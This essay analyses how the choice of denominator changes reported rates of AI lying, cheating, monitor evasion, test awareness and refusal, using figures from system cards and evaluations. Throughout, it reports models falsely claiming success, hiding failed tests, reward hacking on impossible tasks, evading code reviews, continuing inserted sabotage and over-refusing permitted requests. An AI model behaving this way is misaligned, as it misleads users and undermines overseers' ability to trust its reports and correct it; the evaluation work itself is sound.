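Some tasks have no clear pass or fail, so a rate per failed task can't be calculated. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on the same 100 research tasks, most of them open-ended. Another agent compared each report with the code, logs and data behind it. Invented results appeared in 3 of the 100 runs with Claude Opus 4.8, 3 with Claude Sonnet 5 and 36 with Qwen3.7-max.

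The judging agent also recorded many other faults, 1,396 for Opus 4.8 and 1,818 for Qwen3.7-max. Invented results are equal to 0.2% and 2% of those totals. The 2% makes Qwen's problem seem minor, even though it affected more than a third of its runs. Fei and colleagues state which percentages are shares of all faults and which are shares of runs. Otherwise, a reader could easily mistake the 2% for the chance that a report contains invented results.

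Agents that rarely invent results can still write unreliable reports. In 78% of the 800 runs, the judge found that the agent had overclaimed while concealing negative results, and the rates were similar across the eight agents. The agents therefore differ widely when false success means only inventing a result, but most of the differences disappear when the definition also includes concealing negative results.

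### What Fable 5's 4.6% is a share of

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a dishonesty rate for summaries of coding work. According to Digital Applied's guide to the card, *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), the card's chart shows rates of 4.6% for Fable 5, 6.0% for Mythos 5, 3.7% for Opus 4.8, 51.9% for Opus 4.6 and 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6.

Fable 5's 4.6% is the share of selected transcripts whose failures it didn't volunteer when asked for a summary. Anthropic took the transcripts from coding sessions in earlier training runs. It chose sessions that had visible failures, such as tests that didn't pass, and in which the model then in training had misled the user in its final summary. It placed each transcript in the tested model's context, as if that model had done the work, and asked it to summarize the session. The 4.6% is therefore not the share of Fable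 5's coding tasks, or of its failed ones, that it misreports.

The denominator contains other models' failures, selected because they had already led a model to mislead its user. Anthropic expects these transcripts to tempt models to mislead more than usual, so the rate on a random sample of failures could be lower. But the transcripts are also shorter than real sessions with similar failures, and the rate in real sessions could be higher because a model may find it harder to keep track of what went wrong over a long session. The numerator includes summaries that are entirely true but leave out that a requested feature is missing or that the model made a design decision without approval.

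The result is stronger as a comparison between models. All of them summarised the same kind of transcript, and a drop from 65% to 5% is far too large to be explained by small differences in the setup. Anthropic believes that the ranking predicts behaviour in real use, though not the exact rates. The small gaps are much weaker evidence that the models differ. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying model, so the difference between 4.6% and 6.0% must come from chance or from Fable 5's additional safeguards. The difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is even smaller.

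Every task in another test in the same card also ends in failure, because the 500 prompts ask the model to run code, read a file or query a database without giving it a tool to do so. The newer model, Mythos 5, did worse on this test, making up a result in 13% of cases, against 5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic originally selected these prompts because Opus 4.6 hallucinated on them, so this set, too, is harder than a random one.

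### Honesty per failure, harm per run

The argument for measuring false success reports per failure is that only failures test an agent's honesty, so an agent that seldom fails can have a low rate per run even if it lies about every failure. The rate per run can be defended on the grounds that false reports harm users and an agent that fails less often has fewer failures to misreport. On this view, an agent's candor about most of its failures doesn't help a customer who is still waiting for a refund.

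Two hypothetical agents show what each rate leaves out. Over 1,000 tasks, agent G fails 50 and reports success on 40 of those, while agent H fails 200 and also reports success on 40. G misreports 80% of its failures and H 20%, but their users receive the same number of false reports. G is the better choice for this work because it completes 150 more tasks. If the work became so hard that both agents failed half of it, and each still misreported the same share of its failures, G would produce 400 false reports and H only 100.

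The misreporting rate per failure matters most to someone who plans to give an agent harder work than the test contained, as people tend to do with agents that have performed well. But that rate may not stay the same. It was 47% in retail and 3% in telecom, and in AppWorld it fell as the tasks got harder, so a forecast for harder work requires data on failures from that kind of work.

The rate per failure doesn't measure honesty alone either, since it counts sincere mistakes along with lies. Both harm the user equally, but they need different remedies. An agent misled by a forged "Saved" message needs to check its work, while one that detected the failed save needs to report it. Digital Applied describes a case from Anthropic's use of Mythos 5 that combines the two problems. The model rebuilt a revenue workflow and reported that it had verified the work "end-to-end". It had never run the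 workflow, which failed as soon as the user tried it. Even if the model had mistaken the workflow for a working one, its record showed that it hadn't run an end-to-end test.

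## What counts as an opportunity to lie or to cheat?

A count of false success reports includes sincere mistakes. MASK, Ren and colleagues' test of lying, leaves them out of the numerator by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs. This makes the denominator harder to choose, because a model can contradict a belief only if it has one and makes a clear statement.

Each of the 1,500 examples is about one checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has four steps:

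1. The model responds to the prompt that puts it under pressure to misstate the fact.
2. It answers the three neutral questions about the fact. For yes-or-no facts, the researchers add two indirect questions to check that the belief is consistent.
3. Another model reads each response and records what it asserts about the fact, if anything. "Some people say" doesn't count as an assertion, but "all scientific evidence indicates" does.
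4. A program compares the records. The response is honest if the statement under pressure matches the belief, and a lie if it contradicts the belief. If the model avoided a clear statement under pressure, the response is evasive. If its neutral answers were inconsistent or showed that it didn't know, the model has no belief to contradict.

The honesty score is 100% minus the percentage of all examples on which the model lied, so an evasion raises it as much as an honest answer does. In the first results, from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of the examples, the lowest rate of the ten models in the main comparison, which gave it an honesty score of 73.4%. But no model answered honestly on more than 46% of the examples, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet neither lied nor answered honestly on at least 27% of them.

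### Lies per committed answer

A committed answer is one that makes a clear statement about the fact, whether honest or not. Dividing lies by committed answers instead of by all items can reverse a ranking, as in this invented case:

| Invented results for 100 prompts | Model X | Model Y | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 30 | 35 | |
| Honest answers | 20 | 65 | |
| Evasions | 50 | 0 | |
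| Lies per item | 30% | 35% | X |
| Lies per committed answer | 30 ÷ 50 = 60% | 35 ÷ 100 = 35% | Y |

X's honesty score is 70% and Y's is 65%, although Y told the truth more than three times as often. A company that wants as few lies as possible in its press statements should prefer X, if it can accept vague statements. A journalist who reads a clear claim in one of those statements has more reason to doubt it if X wrote it than if Y did.

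Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lie rate per committed answer was at least 26.6 ÷ (26.6 + 46), or 37%. Llama 3.1 405B lied on slightly more of the examples, 28.0% against Claude's 26.6%. Its rate per committed answer would still be lower than Claude's if it gave at least 6% more honest answers than Claude did, for example on 45% of the examples against Claude's 42%.

The rate per opportunity depends on why X gave no clear answer in 50 cases, so neither of these rates quite measures it. If X had a belief in those cases but evaded the question, it could have lied, so the cases belong in the denominator and X lied in 30 of 100. If X had no belief, it couldn't have lied by the test's definition, so it lied in 30 of the 50 cases where it could have. Ren and colleagues' main chart puts evasions, refusals and missing beliefs in a single category, so readers can't separate them. The best denominator for a tendency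 to lie is probably the number of examples on which the model had a belief, including those where it evaded the question.

This choice also affects how larger models compare with smaller ones. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). Larger models may also have consistent beliefs about more of the facts. Suppose a small model has a belief on 60 of 100 examples and a large one on 90, and both lie in half of those cases. Counted over all examples, the small model lies 30% of the time and the large one 45%. We can't tell from the correlation how much of the decline in honesty scores comes from larger models having more beliefs to contradict.

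### Recent Claude models on MASK

Lying rates have since fallen a lot. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives honesty rates of 95.4% for that model, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview therefore contradicted its beliefs on 4.6% of prompts and Opus 4.6 on 9.7%. Opus 4.6 would have a lower lying rate per committed answer only if it gave more than twice as many committed answers as Mythos Preview. That seems unlikely, but we can't rule it out from the honesty rates alone.

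Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 had a lower honesty rate than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. The test used 904 prompts from the public set, which had 1,000 examples when Ren and colleagues released it. Anthropic's account of the test doesn't explain why the numbers differ. With 904 prompts and a rate near 95%, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points either way, so small gaps between models could be due to chance.

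Anthropic traces the drop to cases where the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) steers the model towards a false claim. Mythos 5.1 was more likely to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. Its reasoning identified the claims as false, but it wrote them anyway because it classed them as "low-harm".

Ren and colleagues define a lie as requiring an intention to deceive, but they don't check for one in each case. They rely on the prompts, from which they excluded obvious fiction and silly requests. If a model writes about a moon-landing conspiracy because it treats the request as a harmless writing exercise, its response meets the test's rule for a lie, but arguably not the definition. Counting such a request as an opportunity to lie still seems reasonable, because a reader who never saw the operator's instructions could believe the text.

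Elsewhere in the same system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more honest than earlier models in simulated conversations and less often claimed to have finished work that it hadn't. Both results can be true because a model can become less likely to mislead people on its own initiative but more willing to do so when instructed. A single "honesty" figure would hide this difference.

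### Cheating per run

Evaluators of cheating have a similar problem, because a model that can easily solve a task has little reason to cheat on it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skill, in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters while staying within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. An automated monitor read the record of each run, and AISI calculated the share of runs in which the model attempted to cheat at any point.

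Every model attempted it in some runs, and the rate showed no clear trend with capability. AISI concludes that not just raw ability but also the details of a model's training, including alignment training, matter a great deal. The measured rates are lower limits because the monitor misses some cases.

The rate per unsolved task could differ a lot from the rate per run. Suppose a weak model solves 20 of 100 tasks honestly and a strong one solves 80. Each attempts to cheat in 10 runs, always on tasks it can't solve. The rate per run is 10% for both. Per unsolved task, it is 10 ÷ 80 = 12.5% for the weak model and 10 ÷ 20 = 50% for the strong one. The rate per run could therefore stay flat across models even if stronger models cheat much more often when they are stuck. A flat rate doesn't show that they do, because models might also cheat on tasks they could have solved if cheating is quicker.

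The rate per unsolved task is also harder to measure. A successful cheat looks like a solved task until someone catches it, which is why AISI's staff read the records by hand before publishing capability results. Even then, they don't know whether the model would have solved the task honestly. To find out, they would have to rerun the task with the shortcut closed off. Asking the models doesn't help much either, because they didn't consistently admit to cheating and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

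### Tasks with no honest solution

One of AISI's tests was impossible to solve because of a configuration error. The model tried to cheat so persistently that it set off a security alert. Anthropic makes tasks impossible on purpose, so every model has the same number of unsolved tasks.

On impossible coding problems, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview "hacks at lower rates than all our previous models", where hacking means exploiting a flaw in the task to appear to have solved it. *Reward Hacking*, from the same notes on the system card, gives the percentages for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. The last row has Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later.

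| Hacking on impossible coding problems | No extra instruction | Told not to hack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

Opus 4.7 looks worse than Mythos Preview in the first column and better in the second, so a ranking can reverse even when the denominator stays fixed. But the evidence for either order is weak. All six percentages are multiples of 2.5, which would fit a set of 40 problems. If there were 40, Mythos Preview hacked 15 without the extra instruction and Opus 4.7 hacked 18, a difference that could easily be chance.

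Rates also differ between kinds of impossible task. Anthropic gives models tasks in an ordinary graphical interface, such as forwarding an email that doesn't exist. The model should go back to the user, and it fails if it writes a new email and forwards that instead. Under a neutral prompt, Mythos Preview failed in this kind of way in 13.3% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 24.0%. Mythos Preview's rate was about a third of its rate on the coding problems, although honest success was impossible in both tests. Anthropic later found that Claude Opus 4.8 had lower rates on the graphical interface test than any earlier Claude model, whatever the system prompt encouraged.

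A model's hacking rate on impossible tasks is a poor forecast of its rate in ordinary work, where most tasks are possible. If one task in 50 had no honest solution, and Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of those and none of the others, it would hack 0.75% of all tasks. Anthropic's review of the model's training found that it tried to get around network restrictions to find a shortcut in about 0.05% of episodes, and succeeded in about 0.01%. These rates are so low partly because they cover a single kind of cheating, and partly because the denominator includes all the episodes in which the model had no use for the shortcut.

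### Giving up instead of cheating

A model that can't solve a task honestly doesn't have to cheat, since it can also give up. An experiment published in August 2026 tested whether harder-looking work leads to more cheating. The researchers gave Qwen3-Coder-30B, a model that doesn't reason in writing before it acts, a small programming project containing 10, 51 or 258 errors. The model had to set up an automatic check that blocks faulty code, fix any errors the check found and then submit its work. It could fix the errors, submit without satisfying the check as instructed, or stop without submitting. The researchers ran each version 100 times:

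| Outcome of 100 runs | 10 errors | 51 errors | 258 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted honestly | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Submitted by cheating | 25 | 33 | 22 |
| Quit after making some edits | 57 | 14 | 5 |
| Quit without editing anything | 1 | 50 | 71 |
| Neither submitted nor quit | 2 | 3 | 2 |

More errors led to more quitting, especially quitting without trying. Cheating didn't detectably increase, but with 100 runs per version, the experiment could have missed a change smaller than about 19 percentage points.

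The answer changes if the denominator leaves out runs in which the model hardly tried:

| Share of runs with cheating | 10 errors | 51 errors | 258 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per run | 25% | 33% | 22% |
| Per run without an honest solution | 25 ÷ 85 = 29% | 33% | 22% |
| Per run, leaving out those that quit without an edit | 25 ÷ 99 = 25% | 33 ÷ 50 = 66% | 22 ÷ 29 = 76% |
| Per submission | 25 ÷ 40 = 63% | 100% | 100% |

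The rate in the third row triples when the work looks harder, but the number of cheating runs falls from 25 to 22, so the whole rise comes from the shrinking denominator. Someone who saw only that row would conclude that the model cheats three times as readily. The last row is still useful to anyone who receives the submissions, because none of those at the two harder levels were honest.

A small change to the prompt had the same effect. In the version with 258 errors, the researchers told the model either that only a complete solution would earn credit or that each fixed error would earn partial credit. The model started a real repair in 41 of 100 runs when it was offered partial credit and in 1 of 100 when it wasn't. It cheated in 12 of 100 runs under each prompt.

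Suppose a run counts as serious if the model started a repair or cheated. There were then 12 or 13 serious runs without partial credit and between 41 and 53 with it, depending on how many runs included both a repair and cheating. The model therefore cheated in at least 92% of serious runs without partial credit and at most 29% with it. A developer could advertise the lower rate as a large gain in honesty, although the model cheated just as often and only gave up less. These results come from one model and one type of task, and a model that reasons before acting might respond differently.

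### Coding sessions with nothing to evade

In real use, opportunities to lie or cheat vary from session to session. Transluce studied 8,600 sessions with coding agents, drawn from a public collection called SWE-chat and from its own staff's work. It used another model to judge whether the agent had weakened or bypassed a review of its work without permission, which Transluce calls monitor evasion. It counted a case as severe if the consequences were serious or the misconduct was blatant, and found severe cases in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions.

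Many of the sessions had no review to evade, and counting them lowers the rate without measuring the agent's restraint. The rate per opportunity would be 3.8% if half of the sessions had a review, and 19% if only one in ten did. The judge first looked for a review or other check in each session and recorded no evasion if it found none. Publishing the number of sessions where it found one would let readers calculate the rate per opportunity.

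Transluce also found severe overselling, in which an agent makes its work sound more finished or better tested than it is, in 1.8% of sessions. The two rates are almost equal, but agents probably had far more chances to oversell, since they can do so in almost any session where they report on their work. Agents may therefore be much more inclined to evade a review, when there is one, than to oversell.

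A single user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases in SWE-chat, about nine of the 19 per 1,000 sessions. Transluce suggests that this user's sessions may have contained explicit rules for reviewing code, which gave the agent more rules to break. Excluding those sessions would lower the rate from about 1.9% to about 1%, or to slightly above 1% if the user supplied a sizeable share of all sessions. Neither rate describes a typical user very well. Even with the same agent, a user with many checks could see more evasion than a user with none.

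Dividing by all sessions can mislead anyone who compares models. Suppose two models each evade review in 5% of the sessions that include a review. Careful teams use the first model, so 80% of its sessions include a review, compared with 20% of the second's. The first model then evades review in 4% of all its sessions, and the second in 1%. Transluce warns against comparing models on its data because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

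### Runs in which the model suspects a test

In a staged test, the evaluator can give every model the same chance to misbehave. But a model that detects signs of a test may behave better than it would in real use, so its good behaviour is weaker evidence. Evaluators can address this by counting only the runs in which the model's output doesn't mention that it might be in a test.

Excluding runs in which the model voices suspicion can remove many runs or very few. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 includes results from AISI, which tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. Opus 4.8 voiced suspicion in 26.3% of runs, compared with 21.7% for Opus 4.7, and never sabotaged anything on its own initiative. In another version, AISI inserted the beginning of a sabotage attempt into the record, as if the model had already started it. This gave the model an opportunity it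 might never have created for itself. Opus 4.8 actively continued the attempt in 1% of these runs and Mythos Preview in 7%. Opus 4.8 voiced suspicion in only 1.2% of them, so excluding those would hardly change how often it continued the attempt.

If a model voiced suspicion in 96% of runs, filtering out those runs would leave 40 of every 1,000. Even if the model misbehaved in 1% of unsuspecting runs, there would be a 67% chance of seeing no misbehavior in those 40. Finding none in 1,000 runs would suggest a true rate below about 0.3%, but finding none in 40 would be compatible with a rate of up to 7%.

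The filter can also reverse a ranking. In this invented example, neither model misbehaves when it suspects a test:

| Invented results for 1,000 runs | Model R | Model S |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with no voiced suspicion | 40 | 750 |
| Runs with misbehaviour | 4 | 15 |
| Misbehaviour per run | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Misbehaviour per run with no voiced suspicion | 10% | 2% |

R looks almost four times better over all runs and five times worse after filtering. If users never make the models suspicious, the filtered comparison is closer to what they will see. But R's 10% comes from four cases, and its 40 remaining runs aren't a random sample. They may come from the most realistic scenarios, or be the runs in which R wrote down little of its reasoning. S's 750 remaining runs probably cover a different mix of scenarios.

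A model may also suspect that it is being tested without writing so. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal workings and found evidence that, in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. A filter based on what the model writes would keep any of those transcripts that didn't mention a test.

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic also tried a method that keeps every run in the denominator. It suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and found that the model's behaviour changed only modestly. However, the altered model is not quite the one people use. An evaluator who can't do this could publish the rates with and without the runs where the model seemed to suspect a test, along with the number of runs behind each rate.

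## Should a refusal be counted as a failure, left out or counted separately?

Evaluators can keep refusals in the denominator as failures, leave them out, or report them as a separate rate. The choice is harder than with suspected tests because refusing is the right response to some requests and a mistake on others.

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 0.5% are harmful. It refuses 98% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones.

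| Invented counts | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Refusals | 4,900 | 4,975 | 9,875 |
| Refusals ÷ requests | 98% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Share of all refusals | 49.6% | 50.4% | 100% |

About half of the chatbot's refusals are of harmless requests, although it refuses only one harmless request in 200. This happens because few requests are harmful. If 5% of requests were harmful, only 9% of refusals would be of harmless requests, but that share would rise to 91% if 0.05% of requests were harmful.

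An employee who reads a sample of refused requests sees this last share, the share of refusals that hit harmless requests, and could easily conclude that the chatbot can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The share is also a very weak measure of how many harmful requests get through. If the chatbot refused every harmful request, the share would only fall from 50.4% to 49.9%. If it instead refused one harmless request in 1,000, the share would fall to 17%. Two companies that use the same model but have different customers would get different shares, so the figure is a poor way to compare models.

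### Paired rates in system cards

Anthropic publishes the rates for harmful and harmless requests side by side. For the June 2026 system card of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic tested single requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. The harmless requests were on sensitive subjects but appropriate to answer. For the harmful ones, Anthropic counted "harmless responses", which include safe redirections as well as refusals. It tested the models both through the API, the interface for developers, without a system prompt, and with the system prompt of its consumer site, claude.ai:

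| | Harmless responses to harmful requests, API | Refusals of harmless requests, API | Harmless responses to harmful requests, claude.ai | Refusals of harmless requests, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.71% | 0.40% | 98.29% | 0.99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 0.35% | 98.79% | 0.55% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 98.51% | 0.49% |

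On claude.ai, Sonnet 5 was the best of the four models on harmful requests and the worst on harmless ones. The site's system prompt made every model safer on harmful requests and more likely to refuse harmless ones. Sonnet 5 refused slightly more harmless requests than Sonnet 4.6, and the increase was largest for requests about explosives, including questions on safety procedures and regulation. Through the API, it also did about a percentage point worse than Sonnet 4.6 on harmful requests, mainly because its advice on reducing the harm from illegal drugs sometimes included specific doses.

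Fable 5's rates on claude.ai are close to those in the invented example. But Anthropic chose harmless prompts that a model might mistake for harmful ones, and most real requests are nothing like those prompts, so the rates don't mean that half of the requests Fable 5 refuses on claude.ai are harmless.

Neither rate can rank models alone. A model that refused everything would have a perfect score on harmful requests, and a model that refused nothing would have a perfect score on harmless ones. The trade-off is clearer in a test of coding agents from the same card. Anthropic gave each model 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 permitted but sensitive ones, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. It ran each request ten times. The last two columns give the share of requests that each model would handle wrongly, by helping with a malicious request or failing to help with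 a permitted one, for two different mixes of requests:

| | Refused malicious requests | Helped with permitted requests | Errors if 50% are malicious | Errors if 5% are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 96.21% | 89.16% | 7.3% | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.24% | 94.84% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% | 8.0% | 8.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
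| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.60% | 97.33% | 13.0% | 3.7% |

Sonnet 4.6 makes the most errors when half of the requests are malicious, as in the test, but the second fewest when 5% are. Mythos Preview goes from the third fewest to the most. These totals treat helping with a malicious request and failing to help with a permitted one as equally bad, but the first is usually worse, since working malware does more harm than frustrating a security engineer. With 5% malicious requests, Mythos Preview would be preferable to Sonnet 4.6 only if the first error were at least eight times as bad as the second.

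Some pairs of models can be ranked without choosing a mix or a weight. Opus 4.8 did better than Sonnet 5 on both kinds of request, and Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on both. Economists call this a Pareto improvement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra uses the term for the model's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol in handling unsafe requests safely and avoiding needless refusals. The overview doesn't give the rates, so readers can't tell how large the improvement is. OpenAI also trained Astra to be able to refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk, so its refusal rate on harmless requests may depend on the user.

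Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on its safety tests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Claude Mythos 5.1 also rarely refused harmless requests, but Anthropic found that it gave undesirable responses to harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. Its over-refusal rate alone would not have shown this.

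A test that contains only harmful requests can't show whether a model also refuses harmless ones. On the 112 harmful computer-use tasks in Anthropic's Sonnet 5 card, Mythos Preview refused 94% of the time, and no other model refused more than 86%. But Mythos Preview also failed to help with permitted coding requests more often than any other model. Without harmless computer-use tasks for comparison, its lead could reflect better judgement or just more caution.

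### Three scores for Claude Fable 5

The very low over-refusal rate in Anthropic's tables is for Fable 5 without the product's safeguards. When Anthropic released the model in June 2026, separate classifiers screened every prompt for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI development before Fable 5 received it. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the older Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts in Anthropic's own apps, while API users got a refusal unless they had turned on a fallback to Opus 4.8.

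Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional and academic benchmarks, scored Fable 5 with and without a fallback in which Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 ranked second with 93.18% when the fallback was used, but fell to 94th with 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company used the fallback because Fable 5 refused so often, especially on questions about biology and cybersecurity.

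The first score measures what a user gets from the two models together, and the second measures how often a user without the fallback gets a correct answer. Together they put limits on Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered. Opus 4.8's correct answers account for the difference between the scores, 93.18 − 55.56 = 37.6% of all questions, so Fable 5 refused at least that many. It refused at most 44.4%, because it answered 55.56% correctly. Fable 5 therefore answered at most 62.4% of the questions, and its accuracy on those was at least 55.56 ÷ 62.4 = 89%. The fall to 94th place came from the safeguards and doesn't suggest that Fable 5 knew less science than the 93 models above it.

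Counting refusals as failures barely lowered Fable 5's score on the Vals Index, which combines several tests, from 75.14% to 74.92%. A business user might reasonably ignore this 0.2-point difference, but a biologist who looked only at the index would have missed a serious problem.

Vals AI published enough detail about the later Fable 5.1 to work out all three scores exactly. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that fallback models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks in SRE Bench, a test named after site reliability engineering, the job of keeping large computer systems running. The score was 22.90% (60 tasks solved) with the fallback and 10.69% (28 tasks) with those 195 tasks counted as failures.

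| How to score the 195 tasks with fallback help | Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| By their results | 60 ÷ 262 = 22.9% | What a user gets with the fallback on |
| As failures | 28 ÷ 262 = 10.7% | How often Fable 5.1 solves a task without help |
| Left out | 28 ÷ 67 = 41.8% | Fable 5.1's success on the tasks it handled alone |

The last score is almost four times the second, although both count the same 28 successes. Comparing the last score with another model's score on all 262 tasks would be unfair, because the 67 tasks that didn't trigger the safeguards may be easier than the rest. The fallback affected other tests much less. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, the fallback helped with 23 of 267 tasks, and counting those as failures lowered the score from 85% to 79%.

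### A fairer comparison on fewer tasks

Comparing models on the same subset of tasks removes part of this problem. Evaluators did this with Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks that experts adapted from their own past projects. According to *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), an agent passes a task only if it gets full credit, and one that refuses and produces nothing scores zero. Fable 5 mostly avoided those zeros because it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding app, which switched to Opus 4.8 partway through a task when the safeguards intervened. The app recorded the switch in a separate log, so someone who read only the answers wouldn't have known which model wrote them.

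*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives these pass rates:

| | Tasks Fable 5 handled alone | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 23.8% | 24.0% |
| Fable 5 in Claude Code | 22.8% | 22.0% |

GPT-5.5 leads in both columns, but its lead is twice as large over all tasks. Its pass rate is nearly the same in both, so the tasks that triggered the safeguards were probably no harder than the others, at least for GPT-5.5. On those tasks, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 together passed only 17.6%.

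Both gaps are one or two percentage points, or only a few of the roughly 150 tasks in the full set. The software around the model also affects the results more than the scoring rule does here. Sun and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in five such programs, and its pass rate ranged from 19.1% to 24.0%. At the lowest rate, it would have ranked behind Fable 5.

The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. If it passed 22.8% of the other 65% and the pair passed 17.6% of the refused ones, the overall rate should be 21.0%, not the published 22.0%, which would fit a refused share of about 15%. If refusals count as failures, this difference changes the ranking. With 35% refused, Fable 5 would have passed 14.8% of all tasks, less than the 15.8% that Opus 4.8 passed in the same app. With 15% refused, it would have passed about 19%, more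 than Opus 4.8.

When a model refuses every task, leaving out refusals leaves no tasks to score. A chart in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* shows Fable 5 falling back to Opus 4.8 on 100% of tasks in ProgramBench, a programming benchmark. Counting those refusals as failures would give Fable 5 a score of zero, and including the fallback answers would measure only Opus 4.8.

### Refusals in tests and in use

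How often safeguards interrupted Fable 5 depended heavily on the requests. Artificial Analysis found a fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, most of them science questions, and included the fallback answers in its score. Vals AI found that nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions led to refusals. Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions.

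These figures can all be correct. Most people don't ask a chatbot about molecular biology, so the sessions figure describes a typical user much better than GPQA Diamond does, and a biologist much worse. The sessions figure also counts sessions instead of tasks, so a single flagged prompt would put a session among the other 5%.

The safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in response to a US export control directive and later re-released it with an additional cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the new classifier flagged more harmless coding requests and sent them to Opus 4.8. Fable 5's score on Mercor's software engineering test, APEX-SWE, fell by roughly 10 points to 54.8%. It still ranked first, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 45.3%. Fable 5's results on professional-services tasks hardly changed.

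If Fable 5 had handled every task itself in June, and the newly blocked tasks were typical, a drop of that size would mean that Fable 5 was now refusing about half of the tasks and Opus 4.8 was handling them, which is a lot of refusals for a test of ordinary software engineering. A score that includes fallbacks is therefore valid only for the safeguards in place during the test, and evaluators should publish the fallback rate next to it.

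### Harm among the requests a model didn't refuse

Leaving out refusals can be more misleading when the score measures harm. AgentHarm, a benchmark that Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues released in 2024, gives agents malicious tasks, such as finding someone to forge a passport, and scores how much of each task they carry out. It reports the average harm score over all tasks, the refusal rate, and the average harm score over only the tasks the model didn't refuse. The last figure helps show whether a model tricked into complying can still do the work competently. It's a poor measure of how dangerous the model is to release, because it leaves out the refused tasks.

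A cautious model can look worse when refusals are left out, even if it is no better at causing harm. Suppose a test has 80 complicated tasks that are openly malicious and 20 simple ones whose malicious purpose is disguised. Any model that tries them completes 30% of the complicated tasks and 90% of the simple ones. Model T refuses all the openly malicious tasks but doesn't recognise the disguised ones. Model U refuses nothing.

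| Invented results for 100 harmful tasks | Model T | Model U | Which looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 80 | 0 | T |
| Completed | 18 | 24 + 18 = 42 | T |
| Completed, per task | 18% | 42% | T |
| Completed, per task not refused | 18 ÷ 20 = 90% | 42 ÷ 100 = 42% | U |

T looks more than twice as harmful as U on the last measure, though it carried out fewer than half as many harmful tasks. If the disguised tasks had been the complicated ones, T would have looked less harmful than U.

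Testing a version of a model with little or no training to refuse is a better way to measure what the model could do if it didn't refuse. Anthropic does this in the Sonnet 5 card with "helpful-only" models, which it asked to run simulated influence operations on social media. In one scenario, the aim was to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. The helpful-only version of Opus 4.8 met 73% of the 70 success criteria, compared with 51% for Sonnet 5 and 42% for Sonnet 4.6. Every model faced the same scenarios and criteria, so refusals didn't change the denominator.

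The fully trained versions refused essentially from the start. Counting those refusals as zero harm would give an average score of about zero, and leaving them out would leave almost no tasks to average. The helpful-only results therefore rank the models by how capable they are of running such a campaign, not by how likely the released versions are to do it. To assess the risk from a released model, an evaluator also needs to know how often someone can get past its refusals.

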